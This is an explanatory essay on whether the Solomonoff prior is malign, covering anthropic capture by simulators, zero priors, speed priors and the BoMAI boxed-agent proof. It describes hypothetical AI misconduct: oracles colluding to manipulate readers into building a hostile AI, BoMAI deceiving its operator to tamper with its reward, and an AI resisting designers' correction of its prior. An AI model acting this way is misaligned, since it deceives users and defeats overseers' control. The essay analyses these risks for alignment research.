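This seems a good reply to the claim that guessing is hopeless, although it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Nobody has counted the output rules that read cameras or high-energy events, and the 400 bits in Christiano's example come entirely from the numbers he chose.

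The two sides also disagree about whether agents would try to influence other universes. Christiano points out that if a civilisation tries this with a probability of only 1%, the loss is about seven bits, which is small if the anthropic update saves dozens. The sceptic replies that a civilisation which cares slightly about this goal won't necessarily pursue it 1% of the time, and might never think it worth the effort. Xu answers that most civilisations needn't be interested, because one sufficiently simple universe with interested agents could be enough.

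Timing is another difficulty. Intelligent life takes a long time to appear, and a program that starts writing its output immediately would have finished most of it before anyone was there to control it. Xu suggests that the program could start reading after some huge number of steps, since many huge numbers have short descriptions. Another suggestion is to start when a rare pattern appears at a particular place, so that the agents could produce it whenever they were ready. The direct program has a similar problem, because it has to specify when the camera was switched on.

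### A prior that nobody can run

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. Calculating it exactly requires knowing what every possible program will eventually output, and no program can work this out in general. In 2024, a sceptic used this fact to question the fourth step of Christiano's argument. The sceptic argued that the simulators live inside a program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who does. If they search other computable universes for people using it, they won't find any.

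Simulators might find people using a rough approximation of the Solomonoff prior. But people who need an answer in a reasonable time will choose approximations that favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe to predict one camera is extremely slow. The sceptic therefore thinks that simulators can influence the exact prior, which nobody within their reach uses, but have little influence over the approximations people do use.

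Defenders reply that the simulators only need an approximate understanding of the prior. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what the government is looking for without simulating it and all nine rivals. A chess program has to model an opponent who is modelling it in turn. It can't follow this to the end, but some programs play quite well even if they assume that both sides will move at random after a certain point.

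The sceptic doubts that the errors would stay small. The simulators' approximation contains other agents, who must use a coarser approximation of their own, and so on for many levels. Small errors at one level might completely change what happens several levels up. Also, if the simulators simulate a world whose people are running the simulators' own program, the copy will always lag behind the original. The simulators therefore can't see their own next move in it and have to guess what will happen from general principles.

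Researchers can study such loops with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. The oracles avoid contradictions by answering at random in some cases. For example, if you always do the opposite of what an oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is that each option has probability one half. One critic suspected that any message the simulators tried to send through such a system would turn into random noise. A defender answered that this happens only in special cases. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has still conveyed 99 bits of information.

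The sceptic's point about speed is much stronger against systems that we could build than against the exact prior. A commenter on Xu's post estimated that a direct search would get through about 10^250 programs if every atom in the universe checked one per Planck time (the shortest time that physicists usually consider meaningful) until the universe ran down. That is enough to check every program only up to a length of about 800 bits, whereas Xu's estimate for an important decision was a million bytes. Xu agrees that the problem may therefore not matter in practice, although Matolcsi's version of the argument avoids the difficulty because it doesn't need this prior.

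### Would more data remove the simulators?

A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a different objection. In any world that a program could generate, an agent using the Solomonoff prior eventually predicts as well as the best available program. Its total log loss, in bits, exceeds that program's by at most roughly the program's length. Simulators who keep distorting the predictions must therefore lose their influence as data accumulates.

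In the example with lengths of 380 and 400 bits, the simulators start with a 20-bit lead. They lose one bit each time they give the true outcome half the probability that the direct program gives it, so the two are level after 20 such errors. A single error would also use up the whole lead if the simulators gave the true outcome about a millionth of the direct program's probability.

The reviewer says this guarantee has an important gap because it covers only computable worlds. A world that contains an uncomputable predictor, or reacts to its predictions (for example, by making them come true), is also uncomputable. The reviewer expects the trouble with simulators to disappear once researchers have a better theory of agents that are part of the world they predict.

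A reply to the review points out that the simulators can predict honestly for years and mislead the AI only about a decision where the truth will come out too late or never. Suppose an AI asks which of two designs for a successor is safe, and the simulators' only false prediction makes it choose the wrong one. The simulators may lose their entire lead when the error is discovered, but by then the successor could be in control. More training data protects an AI that can recover from its mistakes, but it gives much less protection in decisions that can't be reversed, which are the ones simulators would care about most.

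The same disagreement arose in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. One commenter argued that an induction method limited to programs of a fixed length and running time would still have a limit on its total error. Another replied that a predictor with its own goals could stay well within any such limit by carefully choosing when to make its few false predictions, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why this was wrong.

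### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth published that post on 4 April 2025. His earlier view, that a well-founded belief in simulators isn't an attack, assumed that reasoning with the Solomonoff prior is correct and that its credences track reality. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University changed his mind. He talked to Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and particularly Sam Eisenstat, who explained the argument slightly differently.

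He was persuaded because an agent using this prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer. Its hypotheses are programs that output its observations, and those observations could in principle come from anywhere, including the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. The agent is therefore surprised that they come from a robot's sensors. Simulators would explain this, because they only want to copy the observations of decision-makers. So the agent counts being in a decision-maker's position as evidence for simulators.

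This surprise seems misplaced to us. We already know that anything that reasons about our universe has to be a physical part of it, so we wouldn't expect a reasoner's observations to come from empty dust. Wyeth now thinks the Solomonoff prior leads to something like a mistake here, which an attacker might be able to exploit. If he is right, an AI could follow the prior perfectly and assign a probability to being simulated that its makers have no reason to share.

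Wyeth compares this argument to one for God. A person asks why they are a conscious being and not a rock, and decides that a conscious creator must have made the universe with them in mind. They then try to do what the creator would want, in case it overturns the laws of nature to punish them. Wyeth used to think that an agent with the Solomonoff prior would reject this reasoning by Occam's razor, because the creator is an extra complication. He now thinks the agent would take it more seriously than we do.

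Wyeth still isn't convinced that the simulators would win. Their universe would need to be simple, and intelligent life would have to evolve there fairly early because, as Demski noticed, specifying a very late time may take too many bits. That life would also have to care a lot about influencing other universes, have enough computing power to do so, and perhaps coordinate with other simulators. Our own universe has to be computable, and the AI has to be able to reason about theirs. Even if all this is true, Wyeth doesn't think the simulators start with much more weight than the alternatives, and he expects their weight to fall over time.

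Wei Dai, whose reply to an earlier post Wyeth quotes, argues that simulators could avoid this loss. Suppose they have the same physics as us and build a trillion full-scale reconstructions of our planet, each with hidden machines that can alter events. It takes about as many bits to locate one reconstruction as to locate the original, so together the reconstructions have about a trillion times its weight. After interfering in one, the simulators can let it run for a while, then stop it and use the resources to start another from a version they haven't touched. The total weight of the reconstructions then stays high even if we never see any interference.

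Wyeth replies that a hypothesis about interference has to specify when it will happen, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, can have a description shorter than 20 bits. As an AI passes more of these moments and nothing strange happens, it should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. However, the descriptions lengthen very slowly, so the possibility could still influence the AI for many years, especially around important decisions.

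Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any robot we built to use it would have to approximate it, and he doesn't know whether the argument applies to approximations.

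## Giving simulated worlds a prior of zero

If a standard prior might favour simulators, a designer could assign zero prior probability to worlds in which the AI is simulated. This proposal came up in 2019, in a discussion of how to stop AIs from making deals with each other. One difficulty there was that an AI might not know which copy of itself it was.

### An oracle that has to know where it is

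In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) define an oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. They warn that most oracles would still have a motive to manipulate their users through the answers.

A counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive to manipulate readers. A machine occasionally erases one of the oracle's answers at random before anyone can read it, and the oracle earns a reward only for the erased answers. An answer that nobody reads can't manipulate anybody, so a manipulative answer should gain the oracle nothing.

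On 5 December 2019, Stuart Armstrong described how two counterfactual oracles could get around this if they knew each other's code. If the machine erases the first oracle's answer and people read the second's, the second's message could persuade them to build a hostile AI, which would then give the first oracle its full reward for having written a manipulative message too. The first oracle could do the same for the second when the machine erased the second's answer instead. Each would be helping the other in a situation where it earns nothing itself, because people have read its answer.

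The deal is attractive because erasures are rare. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, then when one oracle's answer is erased, there is a 99% chance that people will read the other's.

Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its own act will cause, doesn't reliably prevent the deal. The other oracle can commit to the manipulative message first, and joining in is then the best response. Armstrong's alternative has two steps. The oracle first assumes that it and any copies of it will give a harmless default answer, and works out what the other oracle would do. The other oracle gains nothing by helping a partner that won't help it back, so it answers honestly. The first oracle then treats that honest answer as fixed and chooses its own best response, which is also honest.

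The second step works only if the oracle can treat its own choice as separate from everyone else's. An oracle that doesn't know which oracle it is will instead choose the policy that would be best for all its copies to follow, which may be the manipulative one. Armstrong therefore wanted to fix the oracle's position before it chose anything, by telling it that it was the oracle in this box, at this time, answering this question, and adding "if you're not, behave as if you were". He didn't expect this to be very hard.

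A commenter called Ofer asked what was special about "this box". If the oracle is a trained model, a distant superintelligence could have generated its current input and all of its training data. Simulated oracles would read the same sentence about their own boxes, so an oracle can't use the sentence to work out whether it is in the box its makers have in mind.

### Two worlds that fit the same observations

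The reply to Ofer proposed a further instruction, which describes two worlds compatible with the oracle's observations. In the first, the oracle is part of a galaxy whose particles move according to the laws of physics. In the second, another AI simulates the oracle and produces the same observations. Under the instruction, the oracle must give worlds of the second type a prior of zero.

This excludes the possibility that the oracle itself is simulated, but the oracle can still believe that simulated copies of it exist elsewhere. In the earlier example, the rule would remove the 999 simulated positions in world B and keep B's one real AI. Under SIA, the AI then gives world A a probability of 0.9 and world B 0.1, as it did at the start. Under SSA, the position of B's real AI had a probability of only 0.0001 before the removal, so the AI ends up about 99.99% sure that it is in A. It therefore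 becomes almost certain that nobody is simulating it anywhere, although the instruction only concerned whether the AI itself is simulated.

The main attraction of a zero prior is that extra simulated copies can't overcome it, because a trillion times zero is still zero. The oracle in Matolcsi's story would go back to predicting more approval after a war, whatever the simulators wanted.

The reply conceded that the rule would fail against a "godlike" simulator that could simulate the whole reachable universe. Such a simulation would presumably contain the stars and lawful particles of the first description, so the AI could be inside it and still satisfy the rule. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this exception harder to dismiss by arguing, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. On that view, a simulated galaxy is a real galaxy, and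 the instruction would have to distinguish the simulated world from the unsimulated one by what the galaxy is ultimately made of. Chalmers also thinks we can't know that we aren't in a simulation.

Simulators this powerful may be rare. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that a universe like ours could not simulate another one like it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay announcing a published response to Vazza, objects that this doesn't address the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. Bostrom's simulators save computation by faking the stars, and the zero prior is aimed at that kind of simulation. The simulators in Christiano's argument can live in any universe that a short program can produce, including universes where computation takes far fewer resources than in ours, so Vazza's result gives a designer little protection against them.

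### Telling a trained model what to believe

Ofer's second objection was that an instruction can't give a trained model a prior. The simulators can include the same instruction in their simulations.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half to being simulated, and then reads that it should assign zero. A careful simulator would copy that sentence along with everything else, so the model is equally likely to read it whether or not it is simulated. Reading it therefore leaves the probability at one half.

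Training rewards a model for giving answers with a low loss, which is a measure of error. In a simulation, the simulator can decide which answer has the lowest loss, regardless of any instruction to give simulated worlds a prior of zero. A model trained to follow instructions might still behave as if it had accepted this one, but that behaviour would come from its earlier training, and the designers would need some reason to think that training covered such an unusual request.

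The prior has to be set before anyone asks the AI a question. If a program keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and their weights, its designer can delete the entries for simulated worlds, but a neural network doesn't come with such a list.

In the discussion under Kosoy's review of Xu, someone doubted that programmers would ever have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses. Humans don't seem to inherit a particular rule for connecting physical descriptions of the world to their own experience, and if they have such rules, they get them through a complicated mixture of learning and feedback. Kosoy replied that programmers write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so they do control which hypotheses the AI can use.

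Designers can influence what a network learns easily by choosing its architecture and training method. But to assign a prior of zero only to the hypotheses that contain simulators, they would need a way to find those hypotheses, and these choices don't give them one.

### Kosoy's atheist prior

Kosoy has suggested that designers might find these hypotheses by studying who would be likely to run simulations. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a collection of her brief posts, proposes a field called metacosmology, which would have four tasks:

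1. Study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life.
2. Study what the minds in those universes want, and more generally what kinds of mind they are.
3. Study how many resources their civilisations have, and how those civilisations tend to develop.
4. Combine the results into a probability distribution over specific simulation hypotheses.

The fourth task would turn a vague worry about simulators into somewhat detailed hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that civilisations in universes with a certain physics tend to want a certain thing, have the resources to run a certain number of simulations, and would use them to influence a certain kind of decision. Kosoy says designers might, in principle, use this knowledge to engineer an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses.

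She doesn't give a procedure. The obvious one would be to compare the AI's hypotheses with the distribution and remove those that match. The advantage over Armstrong's two worlds is that the designers wouldn't have to rely on one short description to cover every kind of simulation, but they would have to remove nearly all of the simulators' weight.

Suppose an AI would otherwise have a simulation credence of 0.99, and the designers remove 95% of the prior weight on simulation hypotheses. Base reality keeps its weight of 0.01, and the simulation hypotheses the designers missed keep 5% of 0.99, or 0.0495. When these weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the simulation credence is 0.0495 / 0.0595, or about 0.83. To get it below 0.01, the designers can miss only about one part in 10,000 of the original simulation weight.

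Kosoy warns that engineering such a prior might be very difficult. Metacosmology is a hypothetical field, and its first task would require surveying universes that nobody can observe. She also says that a superintelligent AI's knowledge of metacosmology determines how much risk it poses through the influence of potential simulators. An AI that understood the subject better than its designers could think of simulators they hadn't listed, and the atheist prior wouldn't cover those.

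The research could also be dangerous to the people doing it. Kosoy calls knowledge of metacosmology a potential "infohazard", meaning information that can cause harm just by being known. A simulator might blackmail a person who worked out what it wanted, so she thinks researchers would have to commit in advance to refusing. Her physicalist theory, which she explains on AXRP, instead changes how the AI frames its hypotheses.

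### Planets that nobody computes

Even a perfect list of simulations would miss some ways a distant agent could control what an AI observes. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, had raised this problem by June 2017 in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*.

In her example, a person will sit in a sealed room and think for a year. Other people don't want to wait, so they ask an AI to predict what that person will say at the end. The AI learns from a record of earlier sensor data. An alien civilisation guesses what that record might look like and runs many similar AIs on its guess. The aliens then feed those AIs a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' AI predicted it. As with Matolcsi's oracle, enough copies would lead the humans' AI to predict that message.

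Taylor argues that even if we exclude the aliens' simulations because the people in them aren't real, the aliens could use physical planets instead. They could fill some of the many galaxies with "zoos", planets arranged to look like those where life evolves naturally. Tiny robots on each planet would influence what the person in the room says. A zero prior on simulated worlds would not exclude the zoos, because the planet, the person and the AI would all be physical.

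Suppose there are one natural Earth, 1,000 zoo planets and a million simulations, all containing AIs with the same observations. An AI that divides its credence equally among these worlds gives the natural Earth a probability of about one in a million. Giving the simulations a prior of zero raises this to one in 1,001. The AI is then certain that it is in base reality but still 99.9% sure that aliens are arranging what it sees.

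Zoos would probably take far more resources to build than simulations, so the zero prior might at least make the attack harder. But in this example, the aliens would need only 99 zoos to give the AI a 99% probability of being in one.

A broader rule could exclude every world in which a powerful agent arranges the AI's observations. But an AI's own makers often do this, for instance when they choose its training data or build an environment to test it in. An AI that took the rule literally would have to deny ordinary facts about how it came to exist. The designers could instead exclude only worlds arranged by distant or hostile agents, but they would then have to define those terms precisely enough to build them into a prior.

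A rule against computation can also exclude too much. For example, our universe might be one of the outputs of a machine that runs every possible program, a few steps of each at a time. Such a universe could exist without anyone designing it or wanting anything from an AI inside it, so excluding it does nothing to prevent anthropic capture. One participant in an online discussion of such hypotheses found it hard to see how anyone could argue against giving them a significant prior, since they seem consistent and aren't especially complicated. Excluding them might make an AI's beliefs less accurate without making the AI safer.

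### Evidence that can't change a zero

A zero prior also prevents the AI from ever learning that it is simulated. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which says that the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose an AI assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being simulated, and then observes something a billion times more likely in a simulation than in base reality. The odds go from about a million to one against to about 1,000 to one in favour, or a probability of 99.9%. If the AI had started at zero, the same observation would have left its probability at zero, because zero times a billion is zero.

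| Prior probability of being simulated | After evidence favouring simulation by a billion to one |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 99.9999% |
| One in a million | 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 50% |
| One in a trillion | 0.1% |
| Zero | 0 |

Even a prior of one in a trillion allows the AI to change its mind if more evidence arrives. If one observation raised its probability of being simulated from one in a trillion to 0.1%, a second observation of the same strength would raise it to 99.9999%.

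Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* argues that there is no objective way to test whether we live in a simulation. If that is right, a zero prior doesn't stop an AI from learning that it is simulated, because nothing it saw would ever have favoured simulation anyway. The argument seems right for simulations that are indistinguishable from base reality. But some simulators might make mistakes or decide to announce themselves, and the AI could then see things that are very hard to explain unless it is simulated.

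An AI with a zero prior on being simulated would still have to explain observations that suggest a simulation, and it would use whichever remaining hypothesis fits best. Suppose the stars appear to rearrange themselves into the AI's source code. Assume the probability of this is 0.1 if the AI is simulated, one in ten million if its sensors are faulty, and one in ten trillion if the sensors work and it is in base reality. Assume also that the prior probability of faulty sensors is one in a thousand.

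If the AI initially put its chance of being simulated at one in a million, it now puts it at about 99.9%. If it started at zero, it is now about 99.9% sure that its sensors are faulty. It may then stop trusting sensors that work, so the prior of zero also damages its beliefs about things that have little to do with simulators. This harm is separate from what the AI loses if it really is simulated.

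The AI would also have no reason to correct the zero. Armstrong expected his oracle to design successors with a different decision theory, because its own theory does badly in some situations, such as cooperating with a copy of itself. An AI with a zero prior, by contrast, would expect a successor that gave simulations any weight to make worse predictions. If the designers later decided that the zero was a mistake, they would have to change it themselves, and a capable AI might resist.

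One argument for a zero prior is that it would make the AI immune to people who fake evidence of a simulation to manipulate it. But a small positive prior gives nearly as much protection, as long as the AI takes the possibility of a hoax into account. If the probability that hoaxers would produce the evidence is one in 10,000, the evidence can't favour simulation by more than 10,000 to one, so it could raise a prior of one in a million to only about 1%.

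The better argument for an exact zero is that, under SIA, enough simulated copies of the AI can overcome a small prior without any unusual evidence. A designer could try to prevent this by fixing the total prior of all simulated positions at one in a million, however many copies each world contains, and not letting the AI multiply by the number of copies afterwards. Extra copies would then make no difference, but strong evidence could still convince the AI that it is simulated. The designer would have to give up SIA for simulated copies, and would still need a definition of "simulated" that deals with Taylor's zoos.

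## Penalising hypotheses that need more computation

Giving simulated worlds a prior of zero only works if the designer can specify which worlds count as simulated. A computation penalty avoids this problem by reducing the weight of every hypothesis according to the time or memory it needs. A hypothesis that contains a whole civilisation, plus that civilisation's simulation of us, should take longer to run than one that contains only us, so the penalty should fall most heavily on hypotheses about simulators.

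### The speed prior

The best-known penalty of this type is the speed prior, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) pointed out that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He derived his alternative from the postulate that the total prior probability of all the data that no program can produce within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t.

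Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that a machine is computing our universe and thinks it plausible that this machine has limited resources. If so, a history that takes longer to compute is less likely to be ours. This argument was the original justification for a prior that might stop an AI from believing it is simulated, although Schmidhuber wasn't trying to protect an AI from simulators.

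Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that is easier to work with. It takes each program's weight in the Solomonoff prior and divides it by the number of steps the program needs to output the observations x:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to output x), summed over every program p that outputs x.

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, and so does adding one bit to its length. A program's total penalty in bits is therefore its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time.

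Suppose the plain hypothesis, which models only our world, is 400 bits long and takes 2^60 steps to run. The simulator hypothesis is 380 bits long but takes 2^90 steps, because it also has to run the simulators. By length alone, the simulator hypothesis would be about a million times more probable. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to each length gives 460 bits for the plain hypothesis and 470 for the simulator hypothesis, so the plain one is 2^10, or 1,024, times more probable.

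The penalty is mild, though. The simulator hypothesis takes about a billion times as many steps as the plain hypothesis, and is penalised only 30 bits for this. If it took less than about a million times as many steps, its 20-bit advantage in length would still outweigh the penalty.

The result also depends on which speed prior the designer chooses. Schmidhuber defines his original version using a machine that writes its own program by tossing coins. Each new bit takes one toss and halves the time the machine may run. The machine regains that time only if it tosses another coin and gets heads. A program's length therefore counts twice, as Filan and colleagues prove (up to a constant factor). In the example, the total penalty is 800 + 60 = 860 bits for the plain hypothesis and 760 + 90 = 850 bits for the simulator hypothesis, so this prior favours the simulator hypothesis by 1,024 to one.

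Schmidhuber's postulate limits the total weight of slow hypotheses, however many there are, but the limit is too loose to prevent simulators from outweighing the plain hypothesis. In the variant, all the programs that need at least 2^90 steps to produce the AI's observations have a combined weight of at most 2^(−90), while the plain hypothesis has a weight of only 2^(−460).

More data helps in some cases. Filan and colleagues prove that if one program produces the data quickly, then programs that become slower and slower by comparison eventually lose all their influence. But simulators could avoid this if their program were always slower by the same factor. For example, if it always took 2^30 times as many steps, its penalty for running time would stay 30 bits larger no matter how much data arrived.

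### What else the penalty changes

A prior that favours fast programs might predict badly if the world is slow to compute. Filan and colleagues show that their variant predicts well when the data come from a process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. If the process is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. They give no such guarantee for worlds that are harder to compute.

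Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors are computable, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues give methods that take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for their own. They also prove that no method can calculate either prior in polynomial time.

Because this prior is computable, simulators could in principle calculate exactly the prior that their target uses. However, the time they spent calculating it would count against any hypothesis that contained them, so they would probably have to approximate it.

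The penalty also affects beliefs that have nothing to do with simulators. Schmidhuber deduces from his prior that the chance of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), which is about one in a thousand when n is 10. He also predicts that large-scale quantum computers won't work well, because the machine running our universe would need too many resources to run them. He expects apparently random events such as radioactive decay to come from a fast pseudo-random generator.

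An AI with this prior would start with these expectations. When planning for the distant future, it might neglect long futures only because they take many steps to compute. Strong evidence could correct some of these beliefs, but the designer would have introduced them only as a side effect of trying to exclude simulators.

### Reasoning about simulators without running them

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor explains the appeal of a computation penalty. An AI predicting what a person in a sealed room will say shouldn't need to think about aliens. The zoo planets in her example require a large surrounding universe containing aliens, so a prior that penalises computation should favour a model of just the person and the room.

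But Taylor doesn't expect the speed prior to work, because a hypothesis about aliens doesn't have to run the aliens' universe step by step. It can contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning, and use these to estimate how likely it is that the Earth is in a zoo. She thinks such a hypothesis could be both short and fast.

Suppose a hypothesis of this kind is 385 bits long and takes 2^65 steps to run. It is five bits longer than the hypothesis that runs the simulators, but about 30 million times faster.

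| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Steps | Cost in the variant | Cost in Schmidhuber's original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 400 | 2^60 | 460 | 860 |
| Runs the simulators | 380 | 2^90 | 470 | 850 |
| Reasons about the simulators | 385 | 2^65 | 450 | 835 |

In the variant, the reasoning hypothesis is 1,024 times more probable than the plain one, which was itself 1,024 times more probable than the original simulator hypothesis. If these were the only three hypotheses, the plain one would have a probability of about 0.1%.

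A designer could respond by penalising running time more heavily. If the penalty is three bits for each doubling of the running time instead of one, the plain and reasoning hypotheses tie at 580 bits. If it is four bits, the plain hypothesis has 32 times the prior probability of the reasoning hypothesis. But a heavier penalty also favours crude models of base reality over accurate ones. Raising the penalty from one bit to four would give a rough model that runs in 2^50 steps another 30 bits relative to the plain hypothesis, and the AI would need 30 more bits of evidence to discard it.

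The first commenter under Taylor's post questions whether the shortcut exists, because the reasoner may still have to simulate the aliens to know which message they would send. It is hard to see why an Earth that aliens control in some particular way should have more weight than an Earth they never touch. The commenter wonders if Taylor means that each possible zoo has about the same weight as the real Earth, so that the many zoos together outweigh it. In that case, a penalty on computation would do little to change the result.

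The discussion leaves this question open. The commenter's point seems strong if the reasoner has to predict the aliens' message word for word. But a coarse prediction could be enough for some decisions. Matolcsi's oracle, for example, only had to conclude that most simulators would want the humans to give in, and it did so without simulating any of their civilisations. A hypothesis could use a fast model of our world to predict ordinary observations, and use a rough model of the simulators only when an important decision came up.

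There are probably faster ways to predict a camera's output than running the shortest description of our physics. A fast method would use many shortcuts, and a program that lists them all would be long. A program containing intelligent agents could be shorter, because the agents could study physics and discover the shortcuts themselves. In an online discussion of computation penalties, one side suspected that this would give simulators an advantage. The other side replied that the prior also includes short programs that do the same research and then predict honestly.

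If the reply is right, simulators have no special advantage, but some of the most probable hypotheses under a speed prior might still contain agents, or something that reasons like an agent. The penalty gives the AI no direct way to tell which of these hypotheses would predict honestly when it mattered.

A penalty on running time favours simulators whose universes take little computation to run, but such a universe may contain far less computation than ours. Its inhabitants would then have to predict our world with fewer resources than our world uses to run. They might need to do work equivalent to much of our physics, chemistry and biology before they could imitate a single camera convincingly.

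A much harsher penalty could rule out long computations. Taylor reports Paul Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably safe from this problem. Weight sharing means using the same learned numbers in many places, as a convolutional network does when it applies one pattern detector across a whole image. A large enough network with weight sharing could simulate a small universe by applying one rule repeatedly. Without weight sharing, training has to set separate numbers for every step, so the description grows with each extra step rather than only with each doubling of the number of steps.

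Even a penalty of one bit per step would add up to 2^60 bits for a computation of 2^60 steps. That would exclude hypotheses involving simulators, but also the plain hypothesis, leaving the AI with only shallow models of the world. Taylor suggests studying whether a similar argument could work for networks that do share weights.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a computation penalty to prove a safety result about a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who exchanges text with it and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI aims only to maximise its rewards in the current episode, so it should gain nothing by influencing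 the world outside the room.

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work. It might decide that the true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that later changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has seen. Its choice between them therefore depends on its prior, as it would between simulated and unsimulated worlds that look the same.

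Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise memory. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses, or world-models, is a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with two working tapes. The first has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, which the machine can use during an episode. The second is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. A model that tracks changes in the outside world during an episode has to fit them onto the first tape. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work for later. The prior weight of a world-model is proportional to

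β^(ℓ + log2 S) / (S² × N),

where S is the number of internal states the machine has, N is the number of possible machines with that many states, and β is a number between zero and one chosen by the designer. The exponent is the memory available during an episode, since doubling the number of internal states is as useful as adding one cell. With a β of 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight. With a β of 0.001, each extra cell divides it by a thousand, so a model that needs ten more cells starts with 10^30 times less weight.

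BoMAI's prior penalises memory instead of time partly because BoMAI plans using its single most probable world-model. A speed prior divides a world's weight by its running time, so a world that runs forever gets zero weight, but the proofs need the true world to have some weight. A memory penalty can avoid this problem because a room can go on forever without needing more and more memory to describe it.

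A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The match has to hold for every sequence of actions BoMAI could take, including the ones it never tries. One such feature is the number the operator types before the door opens. If somebody then leaves the room and tampers with the number in memory, the altered number doesn't qualify because it depends on those outside events.

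The safety result combines three claims:

1. BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually becomes as accurate as anyone likes about what will happen under the policy BoMAI actually follows. This requires the true environment to be among its hypotheses.
2. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that, after some episode, the most probable world-model never again uses more memory than μ. This is the paper's lemma.
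3. Any world-model that is accurate enough but isn't benign uses more memory than μ. This is the paper's Space Requirements Assumption.

From these, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's most probable world-model is always benign after some episode, with a probability that approaches one as β approaches zero. They also show that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

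The lemma holds because false hypotheses rarely outperform true ones for long. If the true hypothesis starts with a thousand times the combined weight of all the others, the probability that the others ever catch up is at most one in a thousand. Lowering β reduces the combined weight of the models that need more memory than μ, so the designer can make their chance of catching up as small as they like.

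A low β slows learning, though. Suppose a slightly inaccurate world-model needs 100 fewer cells than the accurate one, but the two are otherwise equally simple. The accurate model then needs about 100 bits of evidence to become equally probable if β is 1/2, and about 1,000 bits if β is 1/1,024.

The third claim is the weakest part of the argument. It seems reasonable that modelling both the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove it. As preliminary evidence, they report the width of the smallest neural network that did better than the median in each of ten standard test environments for learning agents. Larger environments generally needed wider networks. The two simplest needed 8 to 20 units, while one of the most complex needed 1,600.

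However, two environments that Cohen and colleagues measure as the same size needed networks with 400 and 1,600 units. Those networks also learned to act well, which doesn't necessarily require a full model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter, and they suggest comparing environments where one contains the other.

### What BoMAI's guarantee means for simulators

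BoMAI could be certain that it is in a simulation and still satisfy the theorem. If a world-model contains simulators who always give the reward that the real operator would have given, it is benign, because it predicts the right rewards for every possible sequence of actions.

The theorem is more relevant to simulators who reward BoMAI for causing something outside the room. A world-model containing them isn't benign, so BoMAI should eventually reject it if the assumption about memory holds. But that assumption is less convincing for simulators than for tampering with the computer. The prior doesn't penalise use of the unlimited tape, so the model could simulate a whole civilisation there between episodes. The civilisation could prepare compact instructions for the next episode and store only those on the limited tape. Such a model might need very little more memory than a benign one, and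 possibly no more.

The guarantee also applies only eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about how BoMAI behaves before then. They expect it to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make dangerous plans. This may be true of a model learned from experience in the room, but simulators in a world-model could already know a great deal about other worlds and could wait for the right moment to mislead BoMAI. In an online discussion of an early version, one participant estimated a chance of about one in five that such agents would dominate BoMAI's beliefs at some point.

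Online commenters also objected that BoMAI would produce answers that look good to a person rather than answers that are good. Cohen and colleagues agree that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. BoMAI would also run far too slowly to be practical, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

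### Simulations of a single observer

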